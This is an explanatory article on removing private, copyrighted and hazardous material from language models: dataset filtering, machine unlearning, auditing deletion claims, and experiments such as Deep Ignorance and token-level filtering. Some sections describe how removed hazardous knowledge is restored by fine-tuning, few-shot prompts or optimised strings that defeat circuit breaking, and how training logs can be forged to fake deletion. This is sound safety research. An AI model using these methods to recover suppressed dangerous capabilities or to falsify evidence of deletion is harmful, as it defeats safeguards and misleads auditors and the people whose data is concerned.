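# Filtering training data or editing trained models: who is responsible for removing private, copyrighted and hazardous material

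## Two ways to remove material, and who carries them out

A large language model is a program trained to produce text using a very large collection of writing, most of it copied from the public web. These collections contain material that some people have reason to want removed, such as private details about ordinary people, copyrighted books and articles, and technical knowledge that could help someone build a weapon. There are two ways to remove it. Pre-training filtering removes chosen documents or passages from the data before training. Post-hoc weight editing changes a trained model so that it no longer holds or shows the material. Weight editing includes correcting single facts and machine unlearning, a group of methods meant to make a trained model behave as if it had never seen certain data.

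Whoever assembles the training data does the filtering, and whoever holds the trained model does the editing. These can be two organisations that have never been in contact. Which of them should remove the material depends on what removal costs and who pays, who can prove that it worked, and who is liable if it did not. The answers vary with the kind of material and when someone asks for its removal.

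### One page, from the web to a product

Suppose a page on a village sports club's website gives a member's name and email address and mentions that she missed a season because of illness. Apertus is a convenient model for tracing what would happen to this page because its data sources and filtering code are published along with it. ETH Zürich, EPFL and the Swiss supercomputing centre CSCS first released the model in September 2025.

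The earliest place to remove material is the website. The club can take the page down, or it can ask crawlers, the programs that copy web pages in bulk, to stay away by naming them in a file called robots.txt. The file works only if a crawler's operator identifies the crawler and chooses to comply. According to *Somesite I Used To Crawl* (2024), a study of how websites try to keep AI crawlers out, a site cannot single out a training crawler that does not identify itself as one, and Meta and Perplexity both state that the crawlers they send out at a user's request ignore robots.txt. The member has no control over the file, so she depends on the club.

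If the crawler belongs to Common Crawl, a non-profit that publishes snapshots of the web, anyone can now download the page from its archive. Dataset curators collect and filter training data, then publish or supply it. Hugging Face, a company that also hosts other people's models and datasets, made the FineWeb dataset by cleaning Common Crawl's snapshots. The curator can drop the page, which keeps it from every model later trained on that version of the dataset, but not from models trained on other datasets made from the same snapshots. The English web datasets used for the first version of Apertus are partly overlapping subsets of Common Crawl, according to its technical report (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025), so the club's page could be in several of them.

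The model developer comes next, training the model and deciding what data goes in. The Apertus team filtered the public datasets a second time. They ranked web domains by how much text each contributes, took the top million in English and the top million in other languages, and fetched each domain's robots.txt file as it stood in January 2025. If a file barred AI crawlers from any content, the team deleted that content from all earlier crawls back to 2013. This goes further than the usual practice of checking the file only when crawling, or not at all. But a village club's site may well fall outside the top million, and where the team found no robots.txt, they treated the content as usable.

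Another step replaced email addresses, IP addresses and bank account numbers with markers. It would remove the member's email address but leave her name and illness, because it matches only those three patterns.

Developers can also act during training. The Swiss National AI Institute's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) describes a method in which the model is not trained to predict, on average, one in every fifty tokens (words or pieces of words). These gaps are meant to stop the model from reproducing long passages word for word, but it still learns from the rest of the text.

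Once training ends, the developer can retrain without the page or edit the weights. Releasing the model narrows these options. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model such as Apertus, and the developer cannot recall them. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) points out that each download makes a new copy of the model. That copy includes whatever the model has memorised.

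The deployer comes last, offering a product or service built on a model it may have had no part in training. A deployer can block certain answers, but it also has more places to search for the material. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) lists document stores, caches and saved memories among the places where material can persist after the model is edited. A chatbot with web search could also find the club's page again.

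### What training does to the page

A model's weights are the numbers that determine its output. Apertus comes in two sizes, with 8 billion and 70 billion weights. The weights start out random. The training program runs the model over a batch of text, measures how badly it predicted each next token, and adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have improved its predictions. For the first Apertus, the program repeated this over 15 trillion tokens. In one late stage of training the larger model, a batch held about 16 million tokens, so a 700-token web page would make up roughly one part in 23,000 of it. The page's effect on the weights mixes with that of everything else in the batch, and every later batch changes the same weights again.

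The page therefore isn't stored at a specific location inside the model. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024), a paper by computer scientists and lawyers, contrasts a model with a database, where a curator can search for a name and delete each record that contains it. Nobody can cleanly locate and delete one training example in a set of weights. A developer can instead train a new model on data that lacks the example, but this is expensive.

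Models memorise some of their training text, which means they store it in their weights and can reproduce it. *The Files are in the Computer* (2024), an article on copyright and generative AI, argues that this makes the familiar comparison with a video recorder inexact, because memorised text is in the model, whereas a recorder is not itself a copy of the tapes it produces.

Removing a single document does not remove general knowledge from a model. Countless documents say that Paris is the capital of France, and a model trained on them can state this in a sentence that none of them contains. Bogen and colleagues distinguish information stated directly in training data from latent patterns that a model learns across many texts, and they show how a model can use these patterns to produce information that was removed. A developer might delete every page containing a certain phone number, and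 the model could still produce it because it has learned what phone numbers look like. The sports club member is exposed in the same way. A user who types in her age and address might get back a correct guess about her health, drawn from data on similar people, and there is no document a developer could remove to prevent this.

Filtering removes documents from the training data, so it can stop a model from memorising a text that appears on one page, but it will miss a fact that other pages repeat. Weight editing can target the fact itself, whatever its source. But the edited weights also serve other purposes, so an edit can unintentionally damage the model's answers on other subjects.

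### Who holds the data and who holds the model

One company can fill every role. *Consent in Crisis* (2024), an audit of the restrictions that websites place on crawlers, lists the crawlers that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta use to gather their own training data. OpenAI crawls the web, curates the data, trains the models behind ChatGPT and sells the product, so a complaint about any of these stages goes to the same firm.

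Several parties played a role in creating Stable Diffusion, an image generator. Its training images came from datasets by LAION, a separate non-profit that published only captions and web addresses and left others to download the images. *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation* (2023), a legal study of how such systems are made, counts eight stages between an author's original work and a finished system. It describes the whole process as a "many hands" problem, in which so many parties contribute that it is hard to say who should answer for the result.

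Deployers often add their own data. *AI Supply Chains* (2025) describes a typical chain in which a firm takes a general model and fine-tunes it, or trains it further on a specialised dataset. The example is an app that summarises doctors' visits, trained on hospital data. The firm is the dataset curator for those records, and it can introduce private material that the original developer had kept out of the model. How much it can later remove depends on the arrangement. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) describes one in which the provider supplies the base model and the computing power for fine-tuning, while the client contributes data and expertise. Such a client can delete a record from its own dataset but cannot alter the base model, because it does not hold it.

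Open weights remove that obstacle and add another party, the outsider who modifies a released model. In *Apertus 1.5*, the technical report on the second version, Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) encourage other institutions to continue training the models, fine-tune them or distil them (train another model on their output). These institutions may never learn of the deletion requests the developer has received.

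Swiss AI, the group that publishes Apertus, has changed its mind about who should act on those requests. Under its original usage policy, quoted in *Apertus*, a thread on the Open Source Initiative's forum, users process personal data as independent controllers. In data protection law, a controller decides why and how to process personal data and is responsible for it. Swiss AI also promised users a file of hash values, short codes computed from pieces of text, that would reflect the deletion requests and filter the model's output. Users were to download it every six months. Swiss AI had no such filter when it published the model card, *Apertus 70B 2509*. On the card for the July 2026 version, *Apertus v1.5 8B*, it still had none and now planned to add deletion requests to the data filters and publish new weights at least twice a year.

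So the developer has taken on the removal, and deployers have to replace their copies. But Xu, Turki and colleagues trained version 1.5 starting from the weights of version 1.0, not from scratch. If the sports club member wrote in after the first release, the new filters would keep her page out of the additional training, but the page would already have influenced the weights that training started from.

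### Private, copyrighted and hazardous material

Developers usually learn that they hold private data when someone asks them to remove it, and that person may have discovered the problem only because a product already exists. Filtering the training data then helps only the next model. It can also be unclear what the request covers. Bogen and colleagues give the example of someone who wants her pictures removed from an image model's training data. She may or may not mean to include family photographs with other people in them, or pictures in which she is in the background. Web datasets are not sorted by person, so someone has to search for her pictures with tools that make mistakes.

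For copyrighted work, the owner is the one who objects, either by complaining about particular works or by using an opt-out such as robots.txt, which covers a whole site and can be in place before training. An opt-out system requires the owner to act. When Xu, Turki and colleagues filtered MINT-1T, a large dataset of web pages with images, they excluded only the domains known to refuse AI crawlers, which removed about 2% of the data. Keeping only the domains whose robots.txt files were on record would have removed about 96%. Under the approach they chose, work on domains whose robots.txt files had not been checked stays in the training data by default.

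Even a willing developer may be unable to honour an opt-out, because many datasets do not record where their items came from. The Apertus team noted that filtering by site was not technically possible where an image dataset kept only the address of a hosting service. An owner's interest also extends beyond exact copies. For example, a model trained only on freely licensed pictures can learn what Mickey Mouse looks like from visitors' snapshots of Disney World.

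Normally nobody requests the removal of hazardous knowledge. Instead, a developer or a government decides that a subject is too dangerous, and can do so before training begins. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance* project, for example, filters training data to keep knowledge relevant to biological weapons out of open-weight models. A program checks each document against a list of about 6,000 terms that are fairly specific to the subject. Documents with two or more of them go to a classifier, a small model trained to tell the worrying papers from ordinary biology. Someone has to decide what counts as worrying, which is hard because much of the knowledge is dual-use, as necessary for making vaccines as for making weapons. The filter also affects only what the model learns in training, so a user can still paste a paper into the prompt and the model can work from that.

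### Output filters

An output filter checks a system's answers before users see them and blocks certain ones. It doesn't change the weights, so it removes nothing from the model. Output filters are attractive because a deployer can install or change one without touching the model, which may belong to somebody else.

A filter also has to recognise what it blocks. To stop a chatbot from naming the sports club member, the operator may have to keep her name on a list, even though she asked for deletion. Bogen and colleagues make the same point about Spiderman. Even if a developer removed him from the model entirely, they would still need a filter trained to recognise him.

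EleutherAI thinks suppression could plausibly work only when users can reach a model solely through an interface that the developer monitors. Someone who runs downloaded weights on their own computer can leave the filter off. Some weight edits do little more than a filter, because they make an answer unlikely but leave the information behind it recoverable from the weights. Whether such an edit counts as removal depends on how deletion is defined.

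## What counts as deletion, and whether it can be proved

Suppose the sports club member asks the developer to delete her page after training has finished. The obvious benchmark for deletion is the model the developer would have had without her page in the training data. Machine unlearning researchers call her page the forget set and everything else the retain set, so the benchmark is a model retrained from scratch on the retain set.

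However, there is no single such model. The starting weights are random, the training program shuffles the documents, and processors working in parallel finish in an unpredictable order, so two runs on the same data end with different weights. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, therefore call unlearning exact if training on everything and then removing the forget set yields each possible model with the same probability as training on the retain set alone. Nobody can establish this by questioning one model. Xu and colleagues point out in their survey of unlearning that the definition concerns the whole distribution of models, so matching a retrained model on a finite list of prompts does not meet it.

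### Approximate unlearning

Full retraining is expensive, so many methods aim only to come close. Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026), in *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, measure closeness with a condition from differential privacy, a theory of how much a published result can reveal about one person's data. Let U be the unlearned model and R a model made from the retain set alone. For every set S of possible models, two inequalities must hold:

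Pr[U ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[R ∈ S] + δ

Pr[R ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[U ∈ S] + δ

Pr[U ∈ S] is the probability that the unlearned model belongs to S, which can be any group of models, such as all those that complete the member's email address correctly. e is about 2.718, and ε (epsilon) limits how many times more likely a result can be under one procedure than under the other. δ (delta) is a small extra allowance. If ε and δ are both zero, unlearning is exact.

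If 1% of models trained without the page happen to complete her address correctly, then with ε = 0.1 and a negligible δ, at most about 1.1% of unlearned models may do so. With ε = 10, the limit is 1% times roughly 22,000, which is above 100% and so sets no limit. The condition also rules out a model that gives no answer whenever her name comes up, if models trained without her page would not behave that way.

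Researchers call a method certified if it comes with a proof that it meets these limits. Most of the proofs assume that the training problem is convex, which means, roughly, that it has no false low points where training can get stuck. This is not true of neural networks. Sarmasarkar and colleagues built an auditor, a program that tests whether a method meets its certified limits. It adds a random half of some candidate batches to the training data, runs training, uses the method to unlearn that half, and then guesses from the finished model which batches had been included. Guessing well above chance would be very unlikely if ε were small, so a high score gives a lower bound on the true ε.

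On a small image classifier, further training on the retain set, a popular shortcut, had an ε of at least 81.5. A method with a certificate did worse, at 142.5, because its proof assumes convexity, which doesn't hold for a neural network. For a method certified for neural networks, the audit's lower bound on ε was about zero, but it was still about zero when the researchers set the method's nominal ε to 100,000, which guarantees effectively nothing. A low bound may therefore only mean that the audit is weak, so an audit like this can refute a claim of unlearning but can't confirm one. It also needed at least sixty rounds of training and unlearning, which is practical for a small classifier but hardly for a large language model.

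### Why the weights alone prove nothing

Someone who receives only the finished weights is even less able to verify deletion. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, showed that different datasets can lead to the same weights. Each training step averages the adjustments computed from the examples in a batch, and many different batches have nearly the same average. For any batch that contained the member's page, there may well be another without it that would have changed the weights almost identically.

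Large batches make this more likely. The chance that a batch's average adjustment lies further than a distance r from the overall mean is at most σ²/(b·r²), where b is the number of examples in the batch and σ² measures how much the examples' individual adjustments vary. Doubling the batch size halves this limit, so the averages cluster more closely and are easier to substitute for one another. A developer could therefore do nothing, claim to have deleted the page, and cite weights that are consistent with the claim.

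A training log may not prove that an example was deleted, because the developer can fake entries in it. Under a scheme called proof-of-learning, the developer saves the model at intervals and records which batches it used. A verifier reruns some of the steps and checks that the results agree, allowing for small rounding differences between machines. Thudi and colleagues attacked this scheme too, with a program that finds each step whose batch contains the unwanted example, tries many random batches without it, and writes the closest match into the log. They call this forging. On a small network that reads handwritten digits, with batches of 1,000, the forged steps came within about a millionth of the real ones, measured as distance between weights. Forging is easier for the developer because it already has the genuine log and needs to change only a few entries.

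They conclude that deletion is a property of a process. An auditor therefore has to check which algorithm the developer ran and on what data. This applies to certified methods too, because a certificate covers an algorithm and somebody still has to confirm that the developer used it.

Later work suggests that forging is harder than it first appeared. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024) reports that replacing whole batches leaves errors several orders of magnitude larger than ordinary rounding differences, so a careful verifier would notice. Replacing a single example in a batch gave mixed results, with errors sometimes close to the rounding noise. This case is more worrying because a deletion request often concerns a single example. *The Measure of Deception* (2025) adds a mathematical bound on how rare usable forged data is. *zkUnlearner* (2025) proposes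 defences against two known forging attacks as part of a system built on zero-knowledge proofs, which let a developer show that it carried out a computation correctly without revealing the data. All of this work helps an auditor who has a record of the training, but not one who has only the weights.

### When the order of training matters

A developer who tries in good faith to delete data can also fail. Many practical methods for large language models are local, meaning that they use only the forget set and not the rest of the training data. The simplest is gradient ascent, which runs training in reverse on the forget set to make the model worse at predicting it. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (Yu, He and colleagues, 2025) examines whether such methods can achieve retrain equivalence, meaning that the model's predictions match those of a retrained model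 to within a set tolerance.

Two linear models trained on the same two datasets in opposite orders end up slightly different. If identical gradient ascent is then applied to both, each step multiplies part of that difference by a factor greater than one, so their predictions drift apart exponentially. This proves that after enough steps they can't both be close to the same retrained model. Comparing each model with one retrained in its own order would not help in the long run, because the distance between the two retrained models is fixed while the distance between the edited models keeps growing.

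But enough steps of gradient ascent will ruin any model, so the theorem matters in practice only if the drift begins early. To test this, Yu and colleagues took Llama and Qwen models with between 1 and 14 billion weights and trained each on four datasets: general instructions, facts about fictitious authors, mathematics, and refusals of unsafe requests. They varied only when the refusals appeared in training, then unlearned them by the same procedure. The models diverged within a few steps. With gradient ascent on the 8-billion-weight Llama, the log probability of the refusal phrases fell by about 14.9 when the refusals had come first in training and by 2.9 when they had come last. The side effects also depended on the order, and for some models the change in mathematics scores differed by more than 20 percentage points between orders.

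So a method that uses only the forget set and ignores the model's training history can't in general match retraining. The result doesn't rule out methods that use retained data, prepare for deletion during training, or come with a certificate and have fuller access. Those are options for the original developer, but a deployer that has downloaded the weights usually doesn't know the retain set or the order of training.

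*Revisiting the Past* (Rezaei, Saberi and colleagues, 2025) uses a model's training history to remove the influence of unwanted data. The method starts from a checkpoint, a copy of the model saved during training, that predates the unwanted data. It trains this copy on the forget set, records how the weights change, and subtracts a scaled version of that change from the final model. The method often did better than ones that use only the final weights, even with a checkpoint from hundreds of billions of tokens earlier, but it offers no formal guarantee. Developers routinely store checkpoints in case training crashes, but outsiders can rarely get them unless the developer publishes them, as with OLMo and Pythia.

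### Removing data and suppressing outputs

People sometimes want to remove the influence of particular training data from a model, but often they want to change what it produces. Bogen and colleagues call the first goal removal and the second suppression, and they argue that most unlearning methods for generative AI do only the second. A typical evaluation gives the model multiple-choice questions on a hazardous subject before and after the edit and treats a lower score as success. The score measures outputs, and the knowledge may still be recoverable from the weights, as attack tests on edited models have found.

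Removal has the opposite weakness, since a model retrained without a document may still produce something very like it. Exact unlearning allows this, because it requires only that the edited model behave like one retrained without the document, even when the retrained model would give the unwanted answer.

Whether removal or suppression matters depends on the request. If a law requires a developer to remove a record from its training data, suppressing the record in answers probably won't satisfy it. If a film studio wants a chatbot to stop drawing its character, suppression may be enough and removal may not work. The formal definitions fit hazardous knowledge poorly because they start from a forget set, the specific records to be forgotten, and Xu and colleagues note that a capability may come from records nobody has identified.

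*Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (2025) uses a condition of statistical independence that an auditor can test on a model's outputs, instead of a comparison with a retrained model, which the auditor generally does not have. This makes a claim of deletion easier to check, provided that the auditor can say in advance which information the outputs should be independent of.

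### Models built for later removal

A developer can avoid much of this difficulty by planning for deletion before training. Bourtoule and colleagues call their design SISA, for sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training. The developer divides the data into separate parts, or shards, and trains a model on each. The models never exchange updates. The system then combines all the models' predictions into one answer, for example by majority vote.

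A developer can split a million training records into 20 shards of 50,000 and train a separate model on each. When one person asks for deletion, the developer finds the shard that holds her record, removes the record and retrains that shard's model on the remaining 49,999. The other 19 models were never trained on her record, so they can stay as they are. This achieves exact unlearning with about a twentieth of the compute needed for full retraining.

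Slicing can reduce retraining further. The developer feeds each shard to its model in, say, 50 slices of 1,000 records, adding one slice at a time and saving the weights before each addition. Retraining then starts from the last save before the deleted record was added. The total speed-up is (50 + 1) × 20 / 2, or 510 times, if the record was in the final slice, but only 20 times if it was in the first, because the developer has to retrain the whole shard. Averaged over all positions, a deletion takes about a thirtieth of the work of full retraining.

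These figures are for one request. When Bourtoule and colleagues processed 8 requests together on a dataset of purchases, with 20 shards and 50 slices, retraining was 4.63 times faster than starting over. Eight random requests affect nearly seven of the 20 shards on average, so much of the advantage disappears. On ImageNet, a large and difficult image collection, retraining for 39 requests was only 1.36 times faster. Accuracy, measured by how often the right label was among the model's top five, fell by about 19 percentage points because each model had trained on a twentieth of the data. Starting from a pretrained model reduced the loss to about 2 points, but the developer can't remove the data used to pretrain that model in the same way.

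*Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (2021) shows that the guarantee for SISA also depends on people choosing what to delete without regard to the models already published. Many privacy requests don't meet this condition. For example, someone may ask for deletion because a chatbot repeated her details. The paper restores a guarantee by choosing the shards independently of one another.

Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025) apply the idea of separation to a language model in *FlexOlmo*. They first trained a model with 7 billion weights on public data. Each data owner then takes a copy, freezes it, and trains an additional module, called an expert, on its own documents, which never leave the owner. A component called a router decides which experts process each token. Each expert comes with its own row of numbers for the router, so anyone running the model can remove an expert and its row without further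 training.

Shi and colleagues built a version with seven experts, including ones for news, code and Reddit posts, to stand in for data that owners might keep closed. When they removed the news expert, the model got worse at writing news and changed little on unrelated tasks. Only whole experts can be removed this way, so taking out one article means retraining the news expert, and nothing in the public model can be taken out. An optional last step tunes the router with all the experts in place, so other experts' rows in the router may carry traces of an expert that someone later removes. Strict removal would mean skipping or repeating that step. The version without it scored 51.3 on average across the tests, against 52.4 with it.

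Developers have to choose either design before training. Bogen and colleagues note that this kind of removal does not work on a model that has already been trained in the ordinary way, such as Meta's Llama 3 405B.

### Checking a filtered dataset

A filtered dataset is much easier to inspect than a set of weights because it is still text. If the curator publishes it with a search index, the sports club member can look for her email address herself. Rezaei and colleagues report that model providers already find such indexes useful for tracing where a model's output came from and checking whether test questions leaked into training. They would also like developers to record when they train a model on each document. A search for an exact phrase is good evidence about that phrase, but it will miss misspellings, translations and paraphrases.

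Publishing a dataset does not prove that the developer trained on it. If the curator publishes a hash of the whole dataset before training, nobody can later substitute a cleaner version unnoticed, because changing a single character changes the hash. But the hash does not show which dataset a model was trained on, so a developer could publish the hash of a clean dataset and train on a dirty one.

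The developer needs a proof of training data, a record that lets a verifier check that these weights came from this dataset. A proof-of-learning log is one candidate. The verifier confirms that the batches in the log come from the dataset with the published hash, then reruns a selection of training steps. A developer that secretly trained on the member's page can try to forge this log by taking the genuine one and replacing the batches that contain the page, just as it could when pretending to unlearn. Proving from the finished weights that the page was never used is therefore no easier than proving that it was removed.

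An auditor looking for hazardous material may have no phrase to search for, but can draw documents at random and have experts read them. If 0.1% of the dataset were hazardous, the chance of finding none in 3,000 documents would be 0.999^3000, or about 5%. So if the experts read 3,000 and find nothing, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that less than about 0.1% of the dataset is hazardous.

If auditors read 3,000 random documents from a dataset of 400 million and find nothing hazardous, they can be 95% sure only that it contains no more than about 400,000 hazardous documents. If they overlook half of the hazardous documents they read, that limit rises to 800,000. Lowering it to 400 would mean reading about 3 million documents. Sampling is impractical for a single page, because auditors would have to check 95% of the dataset to be 95% sure that the page is absent. Random sampling suits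 broad subjects, where a small remainder may be tolerable, while exact searches suit a named person or a particular book.

Even a perfect search would show only that a document is absent. The model may still have learned the same facts from other pages, such as a local newspaper's report on the member's recovery.

A model can also reproduce text it never trained on. Shi and colleagues gave their models the first 32 tokens of 10,000 mathematical documents and counted a document as extracted if any of ten attempts was at least 90% similar to the original. The expert trained on those documents reproduced 1.6% of them, and the combined model reproduced 0.7%. The public model, which had not trained on any of the mathematics data, reproduced 0.1%, or about ten documents. Some openings have only one likely continuation, so a matching output does not prove that the document was in the training data.

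### Who holds the evidence

With filtering, the curator can let outsiders check the dataset, the filter's code and the record of what the filter dropped. Only the developer can show that nothing else went into the model, because it has the batches, their order and the checkpoints. When the curator and developer are separate organisations, the curator can prove that its dataset is clean, but not that a model supposedly trained on it used no other data.

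The developer holds almost all the evidence for weight editing, including the forget set, the retain set, the original training log and a record of the edit. A deployer that edits downloaded weights can document its changes and test the outputs, but it cannot show that the result resembles a retrained model unless the developer shares the training history. The evidence for an output filter is the deployer's own configuration and logs.

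With SISA, an auditor needs only the assignment of records to shards, the saved weights and the log of one retraining run, all of which the developer keeps. With FlexOlmo, the data owner knows which data its expert was trained on, but whoever runs the model decides whether to load that expert, so an auditor would also have to inspect the running system.

Privacy regulators want developers to be able to demonstrate the measures they take, but proving a deletion can require keeping the deleted data. An auditor needs the member's page to rerun the training steps that involved it. If the developer has erased the page from its archives, as she asked, nobody can rerun those steps, but if the developer has kept a copy for the auditor, it still holds her data. Keeping only a hash of the page would let the auditor look for that exact text in other batches, but not repeat the training.

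## Experiments on models trained on filtered data

Developers of large models rarely retrain them without the unwanted data, but several research groups have done so with smaller models. They train one model on a full dataset and another on the same dataset with a chosen subject removed, then give both the same tests. They know what data each model was trained on, so they don't have to infer it from the weights.

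The largest of these models come from *Deep Ignorance*, a project that EleutherAI ran with the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. It aimed to find out whether a filtered model would still lack knowledge of the missing subject even if someone downloaded the weights and tried to train it on that subject.

### How Deep Ignorance filtered its data

The filter combines a list of technical terms with a classifier. To make the list, the researchers had a language model pick out terms from about 15,000 papers that experts had marked as relevant to biological weapons. They kept a term only if these papers accounted for at least 40% of its appearances in a larger collection that also covered ordinary biology. The list flagged 98% of the relevant test documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were relevant.

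The classifier can then save some of the harmless documents from removal. The researchers set its cutoff at a 1% probability of relevance, so it keeps only documents that it rates as almost certainly harmless.

The strong filter skips the classifier and drops every document with two or more listed terms. It removed 8.42% of about 410 million web documents and 9.36% of the documents in a final training stage with more scientific text. The weak filter treats the web documents the same way but uses the classifier in the final stage, where it removed 4.96% of documents. For both of the main filtered models, the word list alone therefore accounted for most of the documents removed.

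EleutherAI trained each 6.9-billion-parameter model from scratch on 550 billion tokens. It trained the models with filtered data on some of the remaining documents twice so that every model had the same amount of training.

### Scores on WMDP-Bio

WMDP-Bio is a public set of four-option multiple-choice questions. Subject experts wrote them to test knowledge that is related to biological weapons but harmless in itself. A low score suggests that a model lacks this knowledge, but the benchmark doesn't directly test whether a model could help someone build a weapon.

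The questions are also too easy to guess. Always choosing the longest option gets 46% right, compared with 25% for random guessing. When the researchers gave three other models the options without the questions, each model got at least half right. The researchers therefore dropped the 405 questions that all three guessed correctly, which left 868. They also made a version that never shows the model the options together. Instead, the test program calculates the probability the model assigns to each option as an answer to the question, and takes the most probable.

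| Training data | WMDP-Bio, hard-to-guess questions | WMDP-Bio, options scored separately | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |

When each answer option was scored separately, both filtered models did about as well as chance. When the models could see all the options, they still scored nine or ten points above chance, perhaps because they had learned how to guess at multiple-choice questions or had picked up enough from ordinary biology. Filtering hardly changed scores on the general tests. The model trained on weakly filtered data has a higher average almost entirely because of one test, in which the model predicts the last word of a passage.

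The researchers compared filtering with circuit breaking, which edits a trained model to disrupt its internal processing of text about the unwanted subject. Circuit breaking gave lower scores on the multiple-choice questions, and filtering gave lower scores when the options were presented separately. Putting 16 worked examples in the prompt did more to restore the filtered models' scores, while an optimised string of characters worked better against circuit breaking. These tests alone give a developer little reason to prefer either method.

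### Teaching the subject back

Filtered and edited models behaved differently when the researchers trained them further on about 24,000 papers on the subject. This training covered the papers twice, in 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. The filtered models improved but still performed worse than the unfiltered one. EleutherAI reports that they resisted the training more than ten times as well as models edited with circuit breaking and similar methods.

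Even without a deliberate attack, further training on ordinary Wikipedia articles quickly made circuit breaking ineffective, while the filtered models' scores did not change. Deployers routinely fine-tune models on their own data, so a firm that adapts an edited model for customer service could unintentionally restore the removed knowledge, and would probably not test for it.

EleutherAI concedes that 300 million tokens is "not a very large amount". The attack took about 17 hours on two high-end processors, and anyone who can run a hundred steps can run thousands more at little extra cost. The researchers think finding suitable text may be harder, since making the WMDP datasets and questions cost more than $200,000. But the papers used in the attack came from PubMed, a public database of biomedical research, so much of that money presumably went to choosing papers and writing questions. Anyone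 who filters a dataset does similar sorting and ends up with a collection of the removed documents, though EleutherAI did not publish its own.

The researchers also tried to teach the models falsehoods about the subject by training them on papers that a language model had rewritten to be wrong. This worked no better than filtering alone and often raised the filtered models' scores. They suspect the false papers still made the models familiar enough with biology to guess better.

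### Information supplied in the prompt

To measure how well a filtered model can use information that a user supplies, EleutherAI had a language model write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers. The questions were hard for a non-expert to answer without the abstract and trivial with it. When the prompt included the abstract, both the filtered models and the unfiltered one did well. Filtered models with circuit breaking added did badly even with the abstract in the prompt, but further training on the subject undid that protection too.

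So filtering does little if the information is online and the model can search the web. In a footnote, the researchers say such a model would probably offer limited help, because its user could have run the same search. This argument is reasonable for a chatbot that summarises a paper, but less so for a model that can plan and carry out a long task using what it finds.

A developer that keeps its weights private can make use of this weakness. It can train the model on filtered data, store the sensitive documents in a separate database, and give the model access to them only in trusted users' sessions. If the weights are open, the developer cannot control what users put in the prompt.

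### Filtering tokens instead of documents

Filtering by document discards a whole page because of one paragraph, and it can miss a relevant sentence in a page about something else. Models can learn from many such fragments together. GPT-2, an early language model, picked up some French from phrases scattered through English pages. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) therefore filtered individual tokens.

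The experiments tested whether filtering could remove knowledge of medicine while keeping knowledge of biology in models with between 61 million and 1.8 billion weights. Medicine stood in for hazardous subjects because models of this size know too little about those subjects for tests to show a difference. In one version of the filtering, the model read the medical tokens but was not trained to predict them. In the other, a placeholder replaced them.

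The main measure was loss, or how badly a model predicts text. At 1.8 billion weights, the model trained with placeholders predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the compute. With document filtering, the fraction was about one thirtieth. The largest model used only about 100 times as much compute as the smallest, so the figure of 7,000 seems to come from extrapolating the trend for unfiltered models below the smallest one trained. The filtered models also scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions, and one answered an open question by incorrectly saying that bone cysts are a type of bacteria. Scores in other subjects did not drop noticeably, except for a small drop in biology.

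Rathi and Radford then trained the filtered models on medical papers until they predicted medical text as well as the unfiltered model. They compared filtering with RMU, an unlearning method that pushes a model's internal representations of a subject towards a random direction. At the largest model size, undoing document filtering took 1.5 times as many training tokens as undoing RMU, and undoing token replacement took 13 times as many.

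Removing knowledge might also make a model harder to control, since the model may need to recognise a subject to refuse to discuss it. The researchers trained their models to refuse medical questions and answer others. The model trained with placeholders refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered one, with no notable increase in other refusals. The document-filtered model refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

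EleutherAI suggests that filtering works for precise knowledge found in a small share of documents, but not for general behaviour such as rudeness or willingness to help with harmful requests. A model is unlikely to guess a specific laboratory result, but it can be abusive without having read any particular document. Two other teams had filtered toxic text and found their models were sometimes easier to manipulate afterwards.

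### When the labels are wrong

Every filter depends on labels. When Rathi and Radford flipped some of their classifier's labels at random, even small errors mattered a great deal, and the first few did the most damage. They could compensate for a poor classifier by setting it to remove anything remotely medical, but only in larger models, which could learn other subjects from the remaining data.

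In these experiments, filtering became more effective as models grew, but models with 1.8 billion weights are too small to show whether this trend will continue. Larger models learn more from each example, and Rathi and Radford warn that a sufficiently capable one might acquire a dangerous skill from the few documents the filter misses.

Gradient routing is a training method that tolerates missed documents by reserving some of the network's weights for the unwanted subject. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) presents a version called selective gradient masking (SGTM). When a document is labeled as covering the unwanted subject, the program adjusts only the reserved weights. When a document is clearly about something else, the program switches those weights off, so the rest of the network learns to work without them. Documents with doubtful labels can change any weight.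 After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero.

The method tolerates labelling mistakes because the reserved part specialises early, after which even an unlabelled document on the subject changes the reserved weights more than the others. To measure how much still leaks into the other weights, the researchers trained a model with 64 million weights on simple stories in English and Spanish and tried to remove the Spanish. They left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. The finished model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model that had seen 965,000 tokens of it, or 0.7% of the unlabelled amount. If a filter had missed the same text, the model would have learned from all 144 million tokens. Leakage fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million weights.

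In a more realistic test, Shilov and colleagues removed biology from a model with 254 million weights trained on English Wikipedia. They compared SGTM with a filter that dropped only biology articles and a stricter one that also dropped medicine, chemistry and the environment. SGTM left the model worse at biology than either filter did, and it did less damage to the neighbouring subjects than the strict filter, but training took about 5% more compute to reach the same general performance. Undoing SGTM or the strict filter took training on 92 million tokens of biology, compared with 85 million for the weaker filter and 13 million for RMU.

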